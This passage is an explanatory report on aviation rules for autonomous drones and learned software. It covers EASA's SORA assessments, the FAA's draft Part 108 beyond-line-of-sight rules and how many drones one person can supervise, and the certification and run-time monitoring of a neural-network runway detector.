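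Operators can use their ordinary flights in the same way. In EASA's example, a company starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the authority could let it fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if everything else stays the same. Ten drones flying three hours a day each would take 100 days to log those hours. By the same statistics, a single loss of control would raise the requirement to about 4,700 hours.

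The company must also show that the busier area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them, and that any changes to the drone do not undermine the earlier evidence. This could be a serious obstacle for a manufacturer that updates its navigation software every month. EASA doesn't consider the method feasible above SAIL III. If each level continued to require ten times as many hours as the one before, SAIL IV would take 30,000 hours and SAIL VI three million. A company could use flight experience to move an autonomous drone from farmland to the suburbs, but EASA would have to examine the design before the drone could fly over a city centre.

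### Cost and uneven decisions

Operators have reason to complain about the cost of this system. A small inspection company can write its own procedures and train its own pilots, but it rarely has the design data to show how the drone behaves when a part fails, so it depends on the manufacturer. At SAIL IV, the manufacturer must apply to EASA. If the manufacturer considers the market too small to apply, the company may have to choose another drone or fly where there are fewer people.

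Decisions can also differ between countries. EU law bars member states from keeping their own rules on matters the regulation covers, but EASA's *Drones (UAS)* lists fines, insurance and restricted zones among the matters member states still decide. In a SORA assessment, national authorities should also choose the population maps, and they may raise the air risk class or accept safety measures outside the standard list. The choice of map alone could change the SAIL, because a map based on where people sleep can show a business district as nearly empty.

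An operator who wants to use an authorisation in a second country has to adapt the safety measures to local conditions and wait for that country's authority to confirm them. The authority must respond "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no specific deadline.

Norway, which applies the EU drone rules without being an EU member, grants authorisations for two years and accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). The change to version 2.5 could therefore leave two companies with similar drones flying under different assessments into 2028.

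EASA has tried to reduce the burden. Its stated aim for the new version, in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), was to simplify the process while keeping a high level of safety. It has also built an online tool for the first phase of the assessment, and advises operators to agree the expected SAIL with their authority before they start collecting evidence. Ready-made assessments for common flights should lower costs and improve consistency. They will help less with autonomous operations, which are too new and varied to fit a standard form easily. Those operations depend on the authority's freedom to judge each case, which leads to some inconsistency between decisions.

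### The United Kingdom

The UK kept a copy of the EU regulation when it left the EU system, and its law still defines an autonomous operation in the same words. The main difference is that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority now does the work that EASA and the national authorities share in the EU. It introduced its own edition of SORA 2.5 in April 2025, five months before EASA adopted the method. Operators can no longer use the EU's cross-border procedure to extend an EU authorisation to the UK, so a company that inspects power lines on both sides of the Channel needs permission under both systems.

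## United States drone rules, from a pilot in control to a supervisor of automation

American drone law, much like Europe's open category, began with one pilot watching one drone. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight, where the person responsible cannot see the aircraft directly. Under the draft, that person would not need a pilot's certificate and would not be allowed to steer the drone by hand.

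### One pilot, one drone, in sight

The existing rules are in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA finalised them in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and extended them in 2021 to some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command who has passed a test on the regulations. The pilot must be able to see the drone unaided, may fly only one at a time and must give way to every other aircraft.

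Part 107 allows a drone to follow a preset route by itself, as long as the pilot can still direct it. FAA guidance accepts commands such as climbing, landing at once, going to a new waypoint or returning home, so a pilot can comply using a tablet instead of a joystick. Flying a small drone that nobody could redirect in flight would break the rule, and such a drone would also fall outside Europe's open category.

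Under Part 107, the FAA manages risk mainly through the pilot's knowledge of the regulations and less through the reliability of the particular aircraft, according to the explanation it published with the Part 108 draft (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). This approach is reasonable while the pilot can see the drone and the people under it, but it is much harder to defend when the pilot is in another state.

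### What waivers allowed

An operator can ask the FAA to waive several of these limits, including the requirements to keep the drone within line of sight and to fly only one at a time, by showing that the flight would still be safe. In January 2021 the agency let American Robotics, a Massachusetts company, fly 20-pound inspection drones with neither a pilot nor an observer at the site. To make up for their absence, the company used an acoustic system to detect approaching aircraft, and the drones had to stay below 400 feet at a few rural locations. A person still had to carry out safety checks before each flight, but could do so remotely.

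Other approvals let one person fly several drones. Light-show companies fly hundreds at once, in a fixed choreography over ground they keep clear of spectators. In 2024 the FAA allowed one pilot to fly three 165-pound crop-spraying drones made by the Texas company Hylio, under a separate exemption because they are too heavy for Part 107. The gap between three and several hundred may reflect how much each drone might need from the person, since a light-show operator will hardly ever do more than stop the show.

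Waivers worked poorly for companies because, as DRONELIFE (2025) points out, each had to be in one person's name, and that person was responsible and liable even when flying for an employer.

### Permits, certificates and the people in charge

Part 108 would replace these waivers with general rules for drones flying out of sight, mostly at or below 400 feet. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of permission. The agency could issue a permit quickly for a lower-risk operation. Operators of heavier or faster drones, or bigger fleets, would need a certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a thorough review of the operation. In both cases the FAA would also have to approve the flight area.

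A permit would last two years and cover one type of operation. DroneXL lists these limits:

| Type of permit | Active aircraft | Maximum weight | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb (25 kg) | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb (50 kg) | 3 |
| Civic interest, such as firefighting support | 25 | 110 lb (50 kg) | 3, or any if lives are in imminent danger |
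| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb (50 kg) | 2 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 1 |
| Flight testing | – | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb (25 kg) | 3 |

The population categories run from 1, the emptiest, to 5. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), the FAA would assign them using LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Flights over large open-air gatherings would remain prohibited in every category. A certificate would lift the cap on fleet size and allow surveying drones of up to 1,320 pounds, but the company would need its own training programme and a formal system for finding and reducing hazards.

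Many drone companies objected to the FAA's reliance on population density, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the comments. A mine or power station in a crowded county, for example, may have a fence that keeps everyone out. The companies wanted credit for such measures, and for parachutes. Europe's SORA method already gives operators some of that credit, but the assessment takes longer. The FAA's map is quicker to use, and two companies would get the same result for the same place.

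Two people would share the remote pilot's work. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all the company's flights, and the flight coordinator would watch the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA certificate. The company would decide whether each person was qualified, and the coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the specific model in the past year. A person could therefore supervise a 600-kilogram crop sprayer beyond the horizon without passing the federal test that a real-estate photographer would still have to pass to fly a two-pound camera drone within sight.

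The FAA accepts this because it expects the company and the aircraft to provide the safety it now relies on the pilot for. But the manufacturer would declare that the design met industry standards the agency had accepted, with back-ups for power and propulsion, instead of going through traditional certification. It would also have to fly the aircraft for 150 hours without any failure that led to an unsafe condition.

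By the formula that rules out flight testing as proof of safety for airliners, 150 hours without such a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that these failures happen less than once in 50 hours. Designers who rely on test hours under SORA need 20 times as many at SAIL III. The American requirement can catch a badly flawed design but little else, so safety depends mostly on industry standards.

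### Taking away the joystick

The FAA calls the controls it wants "simplified user interaction". A coordinator could press a button, turn a knob or touch a screen to order a change of speed, altitude or heading, and the drone would work out how to make it. The FAA says the requirement "would not permit pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", including the handheld joystick controllers that hobbyists use.

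Most autonomy limits restrict what a machine may do without a person, but this FAA proposal would restrict how a person may control the machine. A flight coordinator could tell the drone where to go but could never fly it manually, whereas even the F-16's ground-avoidance system lets the pilot take back the controls.

In DroneXL's interpretation, an operator would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. Under that interpretation, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted a design whose instructions didn't require a coordinator. The fact sheet is stricter and lists both positions as required, at least for certificate holders. EU law would class a flight as autonomous if nobody could intervene, but not if a coordinator could order a climb, even if the coordinator did very little.

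The FAA argues that the change has already happened in practice. Drones have no one on board who could take over, manufacturers now depend on technology for safe flight, and "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". If the system flies the aircraft, it makes sense to hold the organisation that chose the system and trained the staff responsible. The agency also distinguishes the heavier, more automated drones it expects under Part 108 from today's small ones, which people often fly by hand.

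Manual control has two practical problems that support the FAA's case. A person steering by camera over a radio link sees the scene slightly late and can easily overcorrect. A coordinator who takes manual control of one drone also stops watching the others.

DLA Piper reports that many operators told the FAA the rule would remove a safety backstop and ground existing operations in which skilled pilots keep direct control. The software company Aloft wrote that "most BVLOS flights today aren't fully autonomous" but combine automation with human control. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would leave most of Part 108 unchanged and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights in which a certificated remote pilot flies by hand or uses a simple preset route.

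How much a joystick helps depends on what has gone wrong. If the drone is following a bad route but otherwise works, a command to climb or turn is enough. If its flight computer has failed, a joystick probably won't help, because a multirotor drone needs that computer just to stay level. Critics have a better case when the drone can't determine its position. A good pilot with a working camera might bring it home by looking at the ground, whereas an automated system might only be able to land where it is. The FAA could ask manufacturers to show what their drones do in that situation before deciding that nobody needs to fly them by hand.

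Supporters of looser rules cite the safety record. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that the FAA had issued thousands of exemptions without "a rash of accidents". That is decent evidence that drones can fly out of sight safely. It is weaker evidence for the draft, because if Aloft is right, many of those flights had a pilot who could take over. The draft would also exclude most of the drones now in use, so much of the record would concern aircraft it does not allow. It accepts only drones made in the United States or in countries with a type of agreement that does not yet exist for drones.

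### How many drones one person can supervise

The permits limit a company's fleet to 25 or 100 aircraft, while the manufacturer's operating instructions would set how many drones each coordinator may watch. Nilsson adds that an operator could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than one person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions", and the FAA would judge plans for flying several drones case by case. Some experts found the draft inconsistent about how closely a supervisor must watch a fleet, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*.

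Researchers often start with a simple estimate. If a drone can look after itself for N minutes between interventions, and each intervention takes I minutes, the number one person can serve is:

n = 1 + N / I

If each drone needs one minute of attention after every 19 minutes alone, one person can supervise 20 drones (n = 20). This leaves the person no spare time and assumes that the drones need help one at a time.

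Experiments suggest a lower number. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulator. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse at 16 missiles. The results also suggested that people start to do badly once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Applied to the drones in the example, that threshold would lower the number from 20 to 14.

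Even two aircraft can be demanding when the person has to do more of the flying. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew one and then two simulated military drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Either an autopilot or audible alerts reduced the workload and improved overall performance. This supports the FAA's view that automation, more than piloting skill, makes it possible to supervise several aircraft.

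Neither experiment closely resembles a delivery company's control room. The Navy volunteers had a steady stream of work, whereas a coordinator may get drowsy during hours when nothing happens, as some pilots did in the European A320 experiment. A drone-to-coordinator ratio based on workload alone would not account for this, because adding drones to keep the coordinator busy also adds drones that can go wrong.

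Emergencies make any fixed ratio of drones to coordinators look doubtful. Suppose one coordinator oversees 14 drones, each drone has one emergency per 100 flight hours, and each emergency takes five minutes to resolve. If emergencies are independent, the chance that a second begins while the coordinator is handling the first is only about 1 percent. But a thunderstorm or the loss of satellite navigation could affect all 14 drones at once. The last drone would then wait more than an hour for help, so it must be able to get somewhere safe on its own.

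A ratio of drones to supervisors is therefore mostly a claim about the automation, and partly an assumption about how people respond when it fails. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to validate such assumptions itself for airliners. There is a good case for the FAA to do the same when a drone manufacturer says one person can watch 20 aircraft, ideally with a simulator test in which several aircraft need help at once.

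### Which aircraft has to give way

Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the rules on right of way. A Part 108 drone would automatically detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B Out, a transmitter that aircraft must carry in busier airspace but not everywhere. Operators would also use approved data services to plan drone flights whose paths do not conflict, a process called strategic deconfliction.

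The difficulty is the small aircraft with no transmitter. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
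- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over ground in population category 5.

The drone would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace and over category 5 areas. It would not need to detect other aircraft at all within 50 feet of power lines, railways, bridges or pipelines.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this proposal. AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 owners and pilots of private aircraft, argued that right of way has long depended on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily, and that a drone able to stop and hover should yield to an aircraft that cannot. It cited a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of how well pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots could see small drones near airports. In every case the researchers modelled, the chance of spotting the drone was far below 50 percent, and for small hobby-type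 drones it was well under 10 percent.

The closing speed and the drone's small size make those results plausible. A crop-spraying aircraft at 120 knots and a drone at the draft's maximum of 87 knots, flying head-on, close at about 106 metres per second. FAA guidance for pilots allows about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so the pilot would have to notice the drone at about 1.3 kilometres. At that distance, a drone half a metre across is 1.3 arcminutes wide, barely more than the finest detail normal eyesight can resolve. The pilot couldn't look for it on a screen either, because the FAA would bar drones from transmitting ADS-B Out.

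The FAA's reasoning rests partly on its expectation that few crewed aircraft will fly so low without a transmitter. AOPA disputes that, citing emergency services, seaplanes, backcountry flying and agricultural work. NAAA, which represents American crop-spraying pilots, sides with AOPA and writes in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Counting low-altitude traffic would do more to settle the dispute than further argument, and the FAA asked commenters for data on part of that traffic, flights with transmitters switched off in controlled airspace.

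The dispute is also about money. The FAA considered requiring transmitters on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost. Some commenters said that sensors able to detect aircraft that were not transmitting would be prohibitively expensive for drones and had not been proven to improve safety. AOPA, whose members would otherwise have to buy the transmitters, replied that newcomers should pay and asked for drones to detect every aircraft in all airspace.

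The pilots have the better argument on right of way, though. Giving a drone priority prevents a collision only if the pilot who has to yield can see it, and the evidence is that pilots usually can't. Either the drone has to detect the aircraft or the aircraft has to broadcast its position. Cheap portable transmitters might be the easier solution, and many commenters were interested in them. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks to ask, among other things, which devices already existed and whether they could warn a pilot when they stopped working. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the GAO, Congress's audit office, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

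### Still a draft

Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024 and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal's publication. The proposal came out almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025, so the final rule was due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 and was still there on the morning of 8 December. The FAA cannot disclose which changes it is considering, so it is not known whether the joystick ban and the right-of-way rule will survive. AOPA wants a revised proposal first, while the drone industry's association AUVSI wants the final rule published immediately and a way for companies with waivers to move to the new system.

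Until a final rule takes effect, Part 107 and its waivers continue to apply. The delay also postpones a less disputed part of the draft, in which operators would report each drone's total flight hours and any loss of control or communication. The FAA could use these reports to calculate failure rates for particular models and to check a manufacturer's claims against far more than 150 hours of flying.

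## Aircraft software that learns from data

The FAA's draft drone rules would rely largely on industry standards for the software that takes over the pilot's work. The industry has not finished its main standard for components whose behaviour comes from training on data. Regulators are still working out what evidence could replace an engineer's explanation of the design.

In a camera-based landing system, a camera in the aircraft's nose films the ground during the approach, and a neural network finds the runway in each image. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. Such a system could guide an aircraft to an airport with no radio landing equipment, or serve as a backup to satellite navigation. EASA studied one with the Swiss company Daedalean and included it as an example in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2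 machine learning applications*.

### Why the usual method breaks down

Engineers normally start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system from those, and continue down to the individual program. Every requirement has to follow from one above it, and engineers test the software against each one. If a conventional autopilot turns left at the wrong moment, an engineer can find the code responsible and the written requirement it was meant to meet.

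Engineers can write the upper requirements for the runway network, such as how precisely it must locate the runway's corners. They can't write the detailed requirements below those, because nobody specifies which combinations of edges and shades make a runway. Instead, training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels on thousands of images. The weights in effect replace the detailed requirements, so the designer cannot show that the detailed requirements cover the upper ones. The FAA says the chain of requirements breaks at this point.

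Testing the code doesn't help much either. For critical conventional software, engineers check that their tests have exercised every part of the program, which can expose unintended branches. A neural network typically runs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can exercise all the code while revealing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. Nobody can test every image, because a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number about 2.4 million digits long. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes more generally that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a very large range of inputs.

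A mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs at once. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early success, in which researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Those networks took in a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers could state exactly what counted as safe advice. For a network that processes camera images, they would first have to define mathematically which images contain a runway. They can still prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly brightening a particular image never moves the runway's estimated position by more than two pixels.

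Some engineers doubt that any of this calls for a new approach. At a 2025 panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace argued that regulators should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how engineers built it. He added that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. This lets investigators reproduce a failure. But an aircraft's camera never captures exactly the same image twice, and repeatability doesn't show what the network will do with a slightly different one. The FAA takes the opposite view to Ford's, stating on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

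### One runway system at seven levels

EASA classifies AI by how people and the system share decisions. EASA (2026) set out levels 0 to 3 in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft concept paper, gives the sublevels. The same camera and network could fall under any of them:

| Level | Who decides | Who can override | What the runway system does |
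|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information only | People, with no direct contact with the system | There is no decision to override | Sorts landing images in the background |
| 1A: augmentation | The pilot | The pilot can ignore the display | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 1B: assistance | The pilot | The pilot can reject the advice | Recommends landing or breaking off |
| 2A: cooperation | The system, in pursuit of the pilot's goal | The pilot, at any moment | Steers the approach the pilot has chosen |
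| 2B: collaboration | The system and the pilot, in pursuit of a shared goal | The pilot, at any moment | Steers, and can break off the approach while the pilot handles another task |
| 3A: advanced automation with a safeguard | The system | A person at a distance, after an alert | Lands the aircraft |
| 3B: advanced automation without a person | The system | Nobody | Lands the aircraft |

Level 3B corresponds to what EU drone law calls an autonomous operation, because nobody can intervene. Level 3A falls outside that definition if the remote person can take over, even if they do nothing throughout the flight.

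A system at a lower level can be more dangerous than one at a higher level. A level 1A system that draws the runway outline in the wrong place could lead a pilot in poor visibility towards a hillside, while a level 3B system on a tiny drone over an empty field could hardly hurt anyone. EASA therefore sets the assurance level separately.

EASA's 2024 guidance described level 2 as "human-AI teaming", according to AIN (2024). The FAA avoids such language. It holds that AI can't be a co-pilot, because a pilot can't reason or negotiate with it and it fails in different ways from a person. The FAA seems right about the wording, since a pilot who expects the runway system to raise doubts like a human colleague may wait for a warning it was never designed to give. EASA's distinction between cooperation and collaboration is still useful, because a system that can break off an approach unprompted needs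 different displays and training from one that only follows the pilot's plan.

### What EASA has proposed and what it is exploring

Levels 1 and 2 are the closest to becoming law. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels. The runway network uses supervised learning.

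The notice alone would not tell a manufacturer everything it needs to do. EASA plans to agree a general framework and then adapt the rules for each field, including aircraft design, drones and air traffic control, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its terms of reference for this rulemaking. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet answered the comments or issued the second proposal. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which the CAAC also used for EHang's air taxi.

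Level 3 is at a much earlier stage. EASA (2026) released the draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. Concept papers are not binding, and EASA could still change this one, but a company seeking approval for a level 3B runway system could use it to see what evidence EASA may ask for.

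The draft covers only systems built for particular tasks in defined conditions. It excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could take on almost any task. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes the draft's reason, which is that this "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The exclusion follows from EASA's method, because an applicant has to declare the conditions a system will meet and provide evidence for them, which is hardly possible if the task is open-ended. The draft does cover large language models, including ready-made ones, but only where a failure would have limited consequences.

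### Oversight by a distant person or by other software

The draft proposes two ways to oversee a level 3 system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person.

Suppose a cargo aircraft lands using the runway system while a supervisor on the ground looks after several flights. The system can easily raise an alert if the network can't find a runway. But if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway and gives that answer a high certainty, the supervisor gets no alert unless other equipment detects the error. An airliner on a normal approach takes about 25 seconds to descend the last 90 metres, and in that time the supervisor would have to turn to the right flight, understand the problem and act.

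A separate oversight system could react in less than a second and would not get drowsy. But it can handle only the situations its designers foresaw, and the designers would have to show that it doesn't share the network's weaknesses. If both used the same camera, glare from a wet taxiway could cause errors in both.

According to the summary, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and guard against relying on it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse what it does, and to stop it in a safe state. An aircraft 60 metres above the ground can't stop moving as a factory robot can, so for the runway system a safe state has to mean climbing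 away, with the pilot or another system flying the aircraft.

Article 14 does not bind aircraft manufacturers directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA anticipated this route in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), when the Act was still a proposal. EASA describes notice 2025-07 as a response to the high-risk requirements, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links EASA's ethics guidance to Article 14 and other articles.

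Remote oversight fits Article 14 fairly well if the alert arrives in time. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the article, which refers to oversight by "natural persons", a term that does not cover software. EASA might answer that people design and supervise the oversight system, and that the article lets the measures vary with risk, degree of autonomy and context. The duty to take the requirements "into account" may also leave more room than a direct obligation would, but whether it leaves enough for level 3B is still an open legal question.

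There is still a practical case for delegated oversight. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot who has watched the runway system make a thousand good landings may be slow to notice a bad one. Independent software could plausibly guard better than a pilot against a narrow, well-understood error, such as lining up with a taxiway. The case is weaker for events outside the declared conditions, where someone may have to improvise.

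### Credit for accidents avoided

Regulators traditionally certify systems based on the harm a failure could do and give no credit for the accidents a system prevents. Under EASA's draft, the agency could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall. A governance board within EASA would decide each case. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system's assurance level could drop below a set minimum.

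If the runway system reliably stopped crews from lining up with the wrong runway, for example, its requirement might drop from level B to level C. The manufacturer would have to do less development and checking work, although a failure would do the same harm. This partly addresses the complaint that certification can block equipment that would save lives.

An applicant needs evidence of a system's benefit before the system has delivered any. EASA's draft suggests "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. A manufacturer could record what the runway system would have done on each landing and compare that with the crew's actions, much as Piedmont Airlines did with early collision-avoidance units. Shadow flights would reveal missed runways and false warnings but not how crews behave once they rely on the system. A company also stands to gain from a generous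 estimate of the benefit, which is a good reason to limit the credit to one step.

### Assembling the evidence

EASA addresses the missing explanation with learning assurance, a set of checks on how engineers trained and tested the model. These checks follow a W-shaped process that EASA developed with Daedalean. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. The W joins two Vs, one for preparing the data and training the model, and one for installing the trained model on the aircraft's computer and testing it there.

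The applicant first declares the operational domain of the whole system, and then a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of the latter for a runway detector. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and only one runway may lie ahead within the normal range of approach paths. The landing must take place in daylight, without fog or other bad weather. These limits would exclude many real landings, including those at some airports with closely spaced parallel runways. They partly reflect what the researchers' image-generating tool could produce. A manufacturer might similarly be tempted to fit its domain to the data it already has.

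This declaration partly makes up for a neural network's lack of traceability. An engineer can't trace an output to a written rule, but can show that the system was working in conditions for which evidence exists. EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing the declaration, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which includes work from the German Aerospace Centre, proposes standard tables for it.

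Next, the applicant has to show that the data cover the domain. EASA wants evidence that there are no gaps, and one method it suggests is to divide the range of conditions into boxes and check each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The number of boxes grows very quickly as conditions are added. The runway detector's approach path has six parameters, so ten intervals for each give a million boxes. Adding four more conditions, such as the sun's height and the wear on the markings, gives ten billion. At ten images per box, the applicant would need 100 billion images. In practice it would have to leave out impossible combinations and argue that some conditions don't affect each other, which relies on the engineering judgement that the boxes were meant to make less necessary.

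The images also need correct labels. If a labeller has marked the wrong corners on a snow-covered runway, the software will learn the mistake, and a test with the same labels won't reveal it. Companies may use AI to label images faster. EASA suggests that such a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but that it does need approval if people use its output unchecked.

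The next concern is generalisation, which is how well the network works on images outside its training data. Ten thousand pictures of one runway look much alike, so a network could score well by memorising the surroundings. The study that defined the runway domain therefore assigned whole runways at random to one part of the data or another. Even this gives weaker evidence than the number of images suggests. If the network succeeds on 100 new runways, with 1,000 images of each, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3 percent of similar runways. More images of the same 100 runways would add very little evidence about others. EASA also asks for evidence that the network's behaviour is stable, so that a little blur or a shadow doesn't change where it locates the runway.

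Pilots and engineers need different explanations of the network's output. A pilot at 100 metres needs to know at a glance whether to rely on the outline, so the display might remove it when visibility falls outside the declared domain. An accident investigator needs to know which features of the image led to the wrong answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examined the internal calculations of a network trained to locate points on a runway. The researchers separated "content", such as the runway's position, from "style", such as its appearance in different light, and found that the predictions depended largely on content. A network that relied on the green grass beside the runway might pass its summer tests and fail in winter. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single model, and the researchers still call the technical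 means of providing such evidence an open problem.

After approval, the operator has to watch for changes from the original conditions, such as repainted airport markings or grit scratches on the camera's cover. The FAA would handle these changes through the safety monitoring it already requires for aircraft in service. Any version retrained on images from daily flights has to go through assurance again. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi maker Joby told the 2025 panel that regulators and industry should find a way to update models without full recertification. Faster approval could bring fixes for known errors sooner. But retraining on snowy runways can worsen results on dry ones, so even a small update probably needs the full set of old tests.

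### A simple monitor behind a complex network

The evidence that a neural network is safe may never be strong enough to trust it with the most critical jobs. Run-time assurance addresses this by adding a simpler monitor that engineers can check by conventional methods. If the monitor detects unacceptable output from the complex component, a trusted backup takes over. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepts that such conventional safety monitors can make the AI component less critical, because they limit what the whole system can do.

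For the runway system, the monitor could compare the camera's estimate with satellite navigation and the runway's stored coordinates. An approach at 70 metres per second might then go like this (the numbers are illustrative):

1. At 150 metres above the ground, the network places the centreline 4 metres to the left, and satellite navigation places it 7 metres to the left. The difference is well within the monitor's limit of 30 metres, so the network goes on steering.
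2. At 90 metres, sunlight on wet tarmac leads the network to mistake a taxiway for the runway. It now places the centreline 150 metres to the right.
3. The monitor waits half a second, so that one bad image doesn't end the approach. The aircraft descends about 2 metres.
4. The estimates still disagree. The monitor disconnects the network from the autopilot and starts a climb that conventional software flies.
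5. The aircraft sinks another 15 metres before it begins to climb, so its lowest point is about 73 metres above the ground.
6. The crew or remote supervisor gets a warning, and the network stays disconnected until someone has decided how to make the next approach.

The monitor does not need to identify which estimate is right, because climbing away is safe in either case. Similarly, the redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX shuts off when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagree.

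In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the main system. In this example, the network is needed because the backup can only climb. Satellite navigation may be accurate enough to detect an error of 150 metres but not to put the wheels on the centreline. The FAA also asks harder questions about whether engineers properly designed the monitor's model of correct behaviour and how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe.

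If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 landings and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million landings, provided the two fail independently. A monitor that wrongly ended one approach in 200 would cause two needless climbs a day at an airline with 400 daily landings, and crews might soon want to switch it off. The arrangement also depends on the aircraft having a safe alternative when the monitor disconnects the network. An aircraft with little fuel left may be unable to make another approach, so disconnecting the network could be the more dangerous choice.

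A monitor can also check whether conditions are still inside the declared domain or whether an image differs too much from the training data. These checks might catch fog or an unfamiliar runway before the network makes an error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) concerns a related signal, the uncertainty of the network's prediction. A second source of position is a more independent check than any of these signals, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence on an ordinary image.

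### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap starts from the principles that AI is a tool and can't be accountable, that frozen systems need different treatment from those that keep learning, and that low-risk uses should come first. Unlike EASA, the agency did not start with a scale of AI levels. It expects its existing rules to cover frozen systems, because those rules already require equipment to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard. It would also treat problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI adds a new risk.

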